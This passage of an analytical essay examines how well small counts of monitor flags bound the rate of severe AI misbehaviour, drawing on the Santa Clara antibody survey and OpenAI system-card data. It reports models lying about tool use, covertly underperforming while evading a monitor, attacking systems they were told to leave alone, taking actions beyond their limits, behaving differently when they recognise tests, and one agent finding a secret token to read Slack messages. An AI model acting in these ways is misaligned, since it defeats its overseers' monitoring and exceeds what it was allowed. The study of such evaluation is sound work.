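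The sensitivity estimate usually comes from a small sample. If the grader caught 18 of 20 known cases, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true value could be as low as 68%. A cautious evaluator can split the permitted 5% chance of error equally between the flagged rate and the sensitivity. The numerator then rises from 3 to 3.7, and the upper limit for 100 runs rises from 3.3% to 3.7/(100 × 0.68), or about 5.4%.

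### When every flag could be false

The rule of three also applies to the grader's mistakes. If people label 400 innocent transcripts and the grader has flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be 3/400, or 0.75%. The running example's raw rate of 0.68% is below that limit, so all 136 flags could be false. When the calibration set does contain mistakes, the numerator is larger:

| False flags in the calibration set | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Limit with 400 innocent transcripts |
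|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/m0 | 0.75% |
| 1 | 4.7/m0 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 6.3/m0 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 7.8/m0 | 1.9% |

A raw rate below the limit is no evidence that the model misbehaves. A raw rate slightly above it is only weak evidence, because the raw rate also has sampling error. In the running example, the grader's true false-positive rate is 0.5%, and people would have to label nearly 5,800 innocent transcripts to have an even chance of showing that there are more flags than false positives alone would produce.

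To rule out a true rate of zero when the raw rate is as low as the 0.063% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, people would have to label about 4,800 innocent transcripts and find no false flags. Reading the 34 flagged results is far easier, and one confirmed case is enough to show that the true rate in the tested runs is above zero. Some fields do not have this option, because nobody can tell whether a positive result is correct by looking at it.

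### The Santa Clara antibody survey

*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey that had this difficulty. On 3 and 4 April 2020, the researchers tested 3,330 people, recruited through Facebook advertisements, for antibodies to the new coronavirus, which are a sign of past infection. Fifty tested positive, or 1.5%.

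To measure false positives, the team used blood samples from before the pandemic. The manufacturer had tested 371 and got two false positives, and Stanford tested another 30 and got none. Together, 399 of 401 samples tested negative, a specificity of 99.5%. For the 30 samples alone, the standard formula gave a variance of zero, so the team instead used a variance based on the width of an exact interval. The kit also detected 103 of 122 known infections, or 84%.

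Applying these figures to the 50 positives gives a corrected rate of 1.2%. Bendavid and colleagues published higher estimates because they first weighted the participants to match the county's population by postcode, sex and ethnicity, which raised the share of positives from 1.5% to 2.8%. After correcting for test errors with three sets of calibration data, they estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected, or 48,000 to 81,000 people. This was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and it implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected.

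Critics focused on the test's specificity, which had a 95% interval of 98.3% to 99.9%. A test with a specificity of 98.5% would be expected to produce 50 false positives among 3,330 uninfected people. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point to The Stanford Daily, adding that the county's true rate was obviously not zero but that the data were consistent with zero. The preprint had warned that its interval for the county's rate would include zero if the specificity was below 97.9%. But that threshold applied to the weighted share of 2.8%, and weighting the 50 positive results does not make them any less likely to be false.

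The published intervals were also too narrow. For the combined calibration data, the preprint gives 2.75% with an interval from 2.01% to 3.49%, or ±0.74 percentage points. The large-sample variance formula gives about ±0.8 points from uncertainty in specificity alone, and the other two sources of uncertainty would widen the interval further. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, also conclude that the team had applied its variance method incorrectly.

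### Thirteen calibration samples instead of two

On 27 April the team issued a revision with much more calibration data. Thirteen sets of samples measured specificity, and 3,308 of the 3,324 samples correctly tested negative. Three sets measured sensitivity, and 130 of the 157 samples correctly tested positive. The estimated specificity was still 99.5%, but its interval narrowed to between 99.2% and 99.7%. Even at the lower end, the test would produce only about 27 false positives among 3,330 people, so the other 23 or so positives would have to be real. The corrected rate before weighting was 1.2%, with a bootstrap interval from 0.7% to 1.8%.

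The revision also changed two old results. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (Gelman, 2020) uses 368 correct negatives out of 371 from the manufacturer, down from 369, and 27 detections out of 37 known infections at Stanford, up from 25. In the original calibration set, the extra false positive would have lowered the corrected rate from 1.2% to 0.9%, while the two extra detections would hardly have changed it.

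The narrower interval depends on treating the 13 sets as one large sample, which is justified only if the test has the same specificity in all of them. That seems unlikely given the counts. The largest set had no false positives among 1,102 samples. A constant rate would produce about five on average, and none only about once in 200 times. Four small sets had 11 false positives among 341 samples, where a constant rate would produce one or two. The specificity seems to have varied with the laboratory, the blood samples or the way people read the kits. The survey's estimate depends on the specificity on those two days in Santa Clara, which nobody measured directly.

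### Gelman and Carpenter's reanalysis

Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. Gelman and Carpenter's first model has three unknowns: the infection rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Each has a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0% and 100% as equally likely. The model gives more weight to combinations that make the observed counts more probable. These counts are 50 positives among 3,330 people, 399 correct results among 401 uninfected samples and 103 among 122 infected ones. Because the prior rules out negative infection rates, the analyst has no negative values to cut off.

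The second model lets the error rates differ between studies. It treats the studies' specificities as draws from one distribution and their sensitivities as draws from another, and it estimates the spread of each. This hierarchical model also needs a prior for those spreads. The table shows how the 95% interval for the infection rate, without population weights, depends on the model and prior.

| Calibration data | Assumption about error rates | Method | 95% interval |
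|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Same in every study | Bayesian | 0% to 1.8% |
| Revision | Same in every study | Bootstrap | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Revision | Same in every study | Bayesian | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Revision | Vary, with a weak prior on the spread | Bayesian | 0% to 16% |
| Revision | Vary, with a stronger prior on the spread | Bayesian | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The bootstrap and the Bayesian method give almost the same interval when both assume constant error rates. Allowing those rates to vary changes the interval much more than switching methods does.

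The upper limit of 16% is far above the 1.5% of people who tested positive because only three studies had measured the test's sensitivity. Three are too few to show how much sensitivity varies between studies, so the weak prior allows for an extremely low sensitivity in the survey. With a sensitivity of 9%, an infection rate of 16% would produce about 1.5% positives. The stronger prior makes such large differences between studies improbable, which keeps the survey's sensitivity between 62% and 96% and lowers the upper limit to 2.1%. Gelman and Carpenter defend this prior as reasonable for a test of this kind, but they chose it by judgement rather than from the data.

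The type of interval also affects whether it includes zero. For the first version's data, Gelman's earlier post gives 0.1% to 1.9% instead of 0% to 1.8%. The post's interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so its lower limit is always above zero, even when the most plausible values include zero. The later paper uses the shortest interval that contains 95% of the probability, which can start at zero. A reader who saw only the post's interval might wrongly take it as evidence that the rate was positive.

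Gelman and Carpenter conclude that the survey provides no strong evidence about the number of infections. The data were consistent with the claim of 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, but also with a rate close to zero. They do not believe the rate was zero, and the county's 956 confirmed cases among 1.9 million residents already set a minimum of 0.05%. The team kept its pooled estimate in the journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), which again reports 1.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.8%, before weighting. Gelman and Carpenter have the better argument about the lower limit, because the team's limit assumes a constant specificity, which its own calibration data contradict.

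None of these intervals accounts for bias in who took part. Lumley (2020), a biostatistician, pointed out that when infection is rare, a little self-selection is enough to inflate the estimate. If 1% of residents had been infected and those residents were twice as likely as others to answer the advertisement, about 2% of participants would have been infected. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports far fewer positives in two other groups from the San Francisco Bay Area that month, with one among 387 hospital patients (0.26%) and one among 1,000 blood donors (0.1%). Patients and donors are not typical residents either, so these results do not establish the county's rate.

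An evaluator of AI models can make the same mistake by pooling innocent transcripts from many tasks. If the grader flags none of 1,102 coding transcripts but four of 150 research transcripts, its combined false-positive rate is 0.3%. That would be much too low for a new test made up mostly of research tasks. If the false-positive rates differ between tasks by more than chance would explain, the interval should allow for that variation.

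### Exact, test-inversion and Bayesian intervals

An exact interval for a simple count contains every rate at which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For one case in 100 runs, the interval is 0.03% to 5.4%. This method uses the actual probability of each count instead of a bell curve, and the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. However, the interval is often wider than necessary.

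Test inversion extends the idea to a corrected rate. The evaluator keeps a candidate true rate in the interval if some plausible sensitivity and specificity would make all the observed counts unsurprising. Suppose the running example's grader flags 136 of 20,000 transcripts, wrongly flags two of 400 transcripts without misbehaviour, and catches 90 of 100 real cases. The interval includes a true rate of 0%, because a false-positive rate of 0.68% would explain all 136 flags and would produce about three wrong flags in 400, close to the two observed.

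A simple, cautious method calculates an exact interval for each of the three measured rates, at a confidence level high enough that all three intervals probably contain their true values. It then combines the endpoints that give the lowest and highest corrected rates. In the running example, this gives 0% to about 1.0%. The Lang–Reiczigel interval for the same data is 0% to 0.88%, and a Bayesian interval with uniform priors is 0% to about 0.6%. The Bayesian interval is shorter than the cautious one because it averages over the possible error rates instead of allowing for the worst combination. All three intervals include zero and the true rate of 0.2%.

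A Bayesian interval lacks the exact interval's guarantee, and when events are rare, its prior can affect it more than the data do. The next table shows 95% upper limits on the misbehaviour rate before and after 100 runs in which a perfect grader finds no misbehaviour.

| Prior | Upper limit before the test | Upper limit after 100 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all rates equally likely | 95% | 2.9% |
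| Jeffreys: more weight near 0% and 100% | 99.4% | 1.9% |
| Based on earlier models, with a mean of 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.27% |

The uniform prior gives almost the same limit as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, gives a limit a third lower, even though both priors are supposed to add little information. The third prior is equivalent to having already seen about 1,000 clean runs from the same model. With it, an evaluator can report a limit of 0.27% after only 100 runs, but that limit depends almost entirely on the assumption that the new model resembles its predecessors, which the test is usually meant to check.

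Gelman and Carpenter reply to such objections that other methods need the same outside information and only make it less visible. For example, treating the specificity as constant across 13 studies amounts to a prior that the spread between them is exactly zero. They cite a non-Bayesian analysis by the statistician Will Fithian, which also concluded that once the specificity could vary, the survey's 50 positives were not enough to reject an infection rate of zero. An evaluator who publishes a Bayesian interval should therefore show how it changes under two or three reasonable priors, and give the raw counts so that others can try other priors.

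### Clustered transcripts

Apart from the differences between calibration studies, every interval so far treats transcripts as independent, which repeated runs of the same scenario are not. The usual adjustment replaces the number of runs with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

Here k is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes are across runs of the same scenario, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and finds no misbehaviour. If the 1,000 runs are independent, the upper limit is 0.3%. With a ρ of 0.2, the effective sample is about 208 runs and the limit is 1.4%. With a ρ of 1, the effective sample is 50 runs and the limit is 6%.

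An evaluator cannot use a clean result to choose among these limits, because ρ cannot be estimated when every outcome is the same. They have to take ρ from other models or tests in which some runs went wrong, or publish the number of distinct scenarios along with the number of runs.

The same applies to calibration sets. If 400 innocent transcripts come from 20 tasks and contain no false flags, up to about 14% of similar tasks could still have a feature that always triggers the grader. A limit of 0.75% would be far too low if the test included several of those tasks.

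Transluce's results for severe monitor evasion show how much one cluster can matter, since a single SWE-chat user accounts for 41 of the severe cases. The headline rate of 1.9% of 4,990 sessions implies about 95 cases, which puts that user's share at about 43%. But the cases in Transluce's chart of users add up to only 76, which puts it at 54%.

Without this user's cases, the count would fall from 76 to 35, and the rate from about 1.5% to about 0.7%. Also removing the user's sessions without misbehaviour would raise the second rate slightly. As an estimate for coding-agent users in general, the rate is uncertain partly because it depends on which users happened to contribute data. Treating the cases as independent gives a margin of about ±0.3 percentage points around 1.5%. Treating each user as one unit gives about ±1.7 points, roughly the precision of three independent cases. The ±1.7-point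 margin is too wide if the user also contributed a large share of all sessions, but the ±0.3-point margin is certainly too narrow.

A bootstrap that resamples whole users would show the problem but not solve it. This user would be absent from about 37% of the resamples and would appear at least twice in another 26%. The estimated rate would jump between about 0.7%, 1.5% and 2.3%, depending mainly on how many times that one person was drawn. Changing that would require sessions from new users rather than more sessions from the same ones.

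Transluce's own 3,671 sessions give an upper limit on the rate of severe cases of 0.08% if they contained none and 0.13% if they contained one. Both limits assume that the sessions are independent and that the judge missed no severe cases. But the sessions may not be independent, because they all came from one organisation, whose staff may share habits and instructions. Many coding sessions also contain no check to evade. If only a tenth of Transluce's sessions contained one, the upper limit for sessions where evasion was possible would be about 0.8%, even with no severe cases.

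## What a near-zero rate shows about a model's propensity

The upper end of a confidence interval gives an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves in situations like the tested ones. To conclude that the model will rarely misbehave in use, an evaluator also has to assume that the grader would have caught the behaviour, that the tests resemble use, that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test, and that the definition of misbehaviour covers the harm that matters. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the interval is narrow.

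OpenAI made a similar argument in its system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026. It ran a simulation like its later one for GPT-6 Astra, using coding tasks from its staff's use of GPT-5.4 Thinking and an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. The rate of severity 3 misbehaviour was 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 Thinking and the finished GPT-5.5, and the monitor never gave a score of 4. OpenAI treats this as additional evidence that GPT-5.5 has a low propensity for severe misalignment when its own staff use it. It cautions that the result does not directly measure safety for outside users.

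### How low the upper limit is

The limit depends on how many tasks the 0.01% is based on, and OpenAI doesn't state that number in the card. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a similar exercise with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, including forecasts for GPT-5.5. If the card's figure also comes from about 120,000 tasks, it represents about 12 flags, and the 95% upper limit on the flagged rate is 0.016%. If it comes from 10,000 tasks, it represents one flag, and the limit is 0.047%.

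OpenAI does give the count for GPT-6 Astra, reporting 34 flags at severity 3 or above in 54,218 tasks. That puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.08%. There were no severity 4 flags, so the upper limit for that level is 0.006% by the rule of three. Missed cases could make both limits too low.

### Whether the monitor would have caught the behaviour

The GPT-5.5 monitor's 97.6% sensitivity to clear severe cases comes from 21 real transcripts. OpenAI had the monitor grade each one ten times, and 205 of the 210 gradings were correct.

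The 210 gradings cover only 21 transcripts, each graded ten times, so they are not independent tests. Ten gradings of one transcript show how consistently the monitor judges it, but almost nothing about how the monitor would judge a different one. All five misses could have come from a single transcript that the monitor catches half the time. If the gradings had covered 210 different transcripts, with the same five misses, we could say with 95% confidence that the sensitivity was at least 95%. With 21 transcripts, we could say only that it was at least 87%, even if the monitor had caught every one. A kind of misbehaviour that makes up a tenth of all severe cases also has an 11% chance of not appearing among 21 transcripts at all, and grading the same transcripts more often wouldn't reduce that chance.

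OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the 21 transcripts. Its reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor flagged, and if the 21 came from those, the measured sensitivity is too high. The monitor also caught 100.0% and 99.1% of the cases in two benchmarks of sabotage by agents, but staged cases are often easier to catch than natural ones.

OpenAI's test with categories removed from the monitor's instructions is a better guide to unfamiliar misbehaviour. In that test, fewer than half of the severity 3 cases kept that score. If the monitor has a sensitivity of 50% to some new kind of severe misbehaviour and flags none of it in 120,000 tasks, the upper limit on its rate is 3/(120,000 × 0.5), or 0.005%, which is still low. However, the test used kinds of misbehaviour that people had already recognised in real traffic. If the sensitivity to something nobody had foreseen were 5%, the limit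 would be 0.05%, five times the rate in the card.

Most of the other cases in that test scored 2, so unfamiliar misbehaviour may be hidden among the lower scores. OpenAI reports that about 7,400 tasks in the Astra simulation (13.62%) scored 1 or 2. If just half a percent of these were actually severe, the number of severe cases would double. To rule that out, people would have to read a random sample of about 600 of these tasks and find no severe cases. OpenAI said in April that it was developing extra monitoring stages to find unusual transcripts with low scores.

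Some kinds of misbehaviour are much harder to catch than others. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately on a software-engineering benchmark and evade detection, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught 2.1% of the cases. If the monitor in the coding simulation is no better, Astra could have covertly underperformed in 0.26% of the 54,218 tasks without the monitor flagging any of them for it.

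### Whether the tests resemble use

OpenAI forecasts how often a model will misbehave by replaying real conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares these forecasts with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT before they looked at the rates in real use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of those rates. The table gives figures for five of the 20 kinds, per 100,000 replies.

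| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was near zero, at 0.0017%, and the rate in real use was about 21 times as high. The researchers say most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that respond differently, and they think many of these can be fixed. Still, if GPT-5.5's 0.01% were too low by the same factor, the real rate would be about 0.2%.

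Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were much better at predicting large changes. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven.

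Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. The language model that imitates the tools therefore has access to the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. When a judge compared a simulated continuation with the real one, it mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% of the time with them, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance. There is also some evidence from real use. In the simulation for its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and it saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of Sol.

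A simulated task covers only one turn, though an agent may take many actions in that turn. If each turn had an independent 0.063% chance of being flagged, which is Astra's rate, a 20-turn session would have a 1.2% chance of containing a flag. The simulation would also miss misbehaviour that develops over several turns.

The tasks may not include the situations in which a model behaves worst. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code accepted into unrelated open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it took such actions in two of 500 runs. Neither rate contradicts the 0.063% from coding tasks, since few software engineers at OpenAI ask for anything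 similar.

Severe misbehaviour has also occurred outside simulations. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI started cybersecurity tests on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype, so the incident doesn't show how often Sol would do the same.

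### How rare a behaviour the simulations can detect

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The threshold is based on a sample of about 700,000 replies and assumes that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. At 0.003%, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten would be 0.5%. If there were up to ten new kinds at that rate, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

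The audit found no new kind, but the threshold depends on the assumption behind it. The researchers support that assumption with one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which their audit of a simulation would have found before GPT-5.1's release. If the audit needed 100 appearances to notice a new kind, the threshold would be almost 0.02%. Under either assumption, the audit would probably miss much rarer failures. For a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the paper's example, a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one.

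Outside evaluators can't use private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, a set of a million conversations that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. One case in a sample of 100,000 is a rate of 0.001%, but a behaviour has to occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size.

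The WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11, so they are useful for telling common failures from rare ones. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat is mostly short conversations without tools, so it would be a poor basis for claiming that a coding agent rarely misbehaves.

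In these studies, GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If the grader missed nine out of ten cases of some behaviour, both rates would be a tenth of their true values and would still match.

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge a related problem in a comparison of 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged all the replies and might have favoured other OpenAI models, a risk they call "marking its own homework". Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

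### Whether the model recognises the test

A low rate of misbehaviour is clearly better evidence of a model's propensity when it comes from simulated conversations than from conventional tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that in 62% to 76% of runs on two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed how someone might grade or monitor the model. This happened in only 0.08% of simulated ChatGPT conversations and 0.12% of real ones. A low rate of misbehaviour in the alignment tests could partly reflect that awareness, but awareness is unlikely to explain much of a low rate in the simulated conversations, where it rarely appeared.

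The advantage was smaller for Astra on coding tasks. OpenAI found signs of test awareness in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. This voiced awareness could explain little of Astra's low rate. If none of Astra's 34 flags came from those tasks, its rate in the remaining tasks would be 0.069%, compared with 0.063% overall. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol.

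Unspoken awareness is harder to rule out. If Astra silently recognised half of the tasks as tests and never misbehaved in them, its rate in the other half would be 0.125%, nearly the same as Sol's 0.135%. No direct evidence shows that Astra does this, but it can do much more reasoning without writing it down than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve half of the competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

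OpenAI considers it more informative to test whether a model can tell real continuations from simulated ones. Given pairs of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time. The simulation is therefore hard for Sol to distinguish from real work, but Astra may detect differences that Sol misses.

A result of zero in an artificial test deserves more suspicion. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed a vulnerable system nearby that they were not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. Astra may respect such limits better, which was a goal of its training. But both models reasoned about grading much more often in this test than in the coding simulation, and Astra's reasoning about grading was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible.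 OpenAI suggests treating such a test like one whose questions the models saw in training, and warns that the zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

### Whether the definition covers the harm

A count of severity 3 cases leaves out less severe misbehaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, though nearly all of the misalignment was low severity. GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and took action when the user had only asked a question. The rate of severe misbehaviour was 0.01% for both models, so it does not reflect these differences.

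The boundary between severity levels can also move. The flagged rate at severity 3 or above rose about thirteenfold, from 0.01% for GPT-5.5 in April to 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol in September. Sol did misbehave more often, but some of the rise may come from two changes in measurement. OpenAI warns that the severity levels in its GPT-5.6 card are not directly comparable with earlier ones, and by September it had also raised the number of categories it tracked from six to 11. For the same reason, Astra's rate of 0.063% does not mean that it is six times as dangerous as GPT-5.5.

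### GPT-6 Astra's 34 flags against 73

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour (34 against 73 in the system card). OpenAI describes four of Astra's flagged cases in detail, but its account of the simulation does not mention any human review of the flags for either model.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. OpenAI later ran the simulation on 50,319 tasks to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with the newer GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 flags, or 0.131%, almost the same rate as before. This suggests that the monitor is consistent, though it could be making the same errors each time. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags, a reduction of 36% with an interval from about 6% to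 57%, which is much weaker evidence of an improvement.

The comparison also depends on the monitor catching the same share of cases from both models. The monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's is often shorter and leaves out evidence that a monitor needs. If the monitor caught 98% of Sol's severe cases and 80% of Astra's, and every flag was correct, the real reduction would be 43% instead of 53%. To explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to catch only 46% of Astra's cases. That seems unlikely for obvious actions such as deleting cloud data, because monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage in OpenAI's tests. It is more plausible for subtle misbehaviour, where the reasoning may be the only evidence.

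### Small rates at scale

A rate of 0.01% means one severe case in 10,000 tasks. An engineer who gives an agent 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, has a 39% chance of at least one severe case in those 5,000 tasks. At Astra's flagged rate, the engineer should expect about three a year. A company that runs a million tasks a day should expect 100 severe cases a day at 0.01% and about 630 at Astra's rate. These figures assume that every flag is correct and that the company's tasks resemble those of OpenAI's staff.

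Even zero flags can leave room for many cases. For severity 4, where each case is part of a broader misaligned plan, the upper limit of 0.006% allows up to 55 cases in a million tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one case can do and whether anyone would notice in time to stop it.

### Upper limits, comparisons and absence

OpenAI's cards and studies can support an upper limit on a model's rate of misbehaviour or a comparison between models, but each conclusion requires different conditions.

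| Evidence | Upper limit on the rate | Comparison between models |
|---|---|---|
| Few flags in a large sample of simulated tasks | Yes, for similar tasks and for behaviour the monitor can catch | Only with another model's results on the same tasks |
| Fewer flags than another model on the same tasks | No, a model can improve and still misbehave often | Yes, if the monitor errs equally often on both |
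| No failures in a test built to provoke one behaviour | Yes, for situations like that test | Yes, if neither model behaves better because it recognises the test |
| Forecasts that match later rates, with one grader for both | No, but they justify applying a simulated limit to real use | They support a predicted rise or fall |
| High sensitivity on labelled cases | No, but calculating a limit requires it | Only if measured on both models |

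For GPT-5.5, the evidence supports a low upper limit on the rate of familiar kinds of severe misbehaviour in coding tasks at OpenAI. It supports a much weaker limit for unfamiliar kinds, and it shows almost nothing about how the model behaves with outside users. The best-supported claim about Astra is that it is less prone than Sol to conspicuous severe misbehaviour in such tasks.

This evidence can't show that a model never misbehaves in a given way, because the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate stays above zero however many tasks it completes without a flag. A developer can get closer to "never" by removing the means to misbehave. For example, an agent without a password can't read private messages, even if it is inclined to. This works only if the agent can't find the password itself, and Astra found the secret token it used to read Slack messages.
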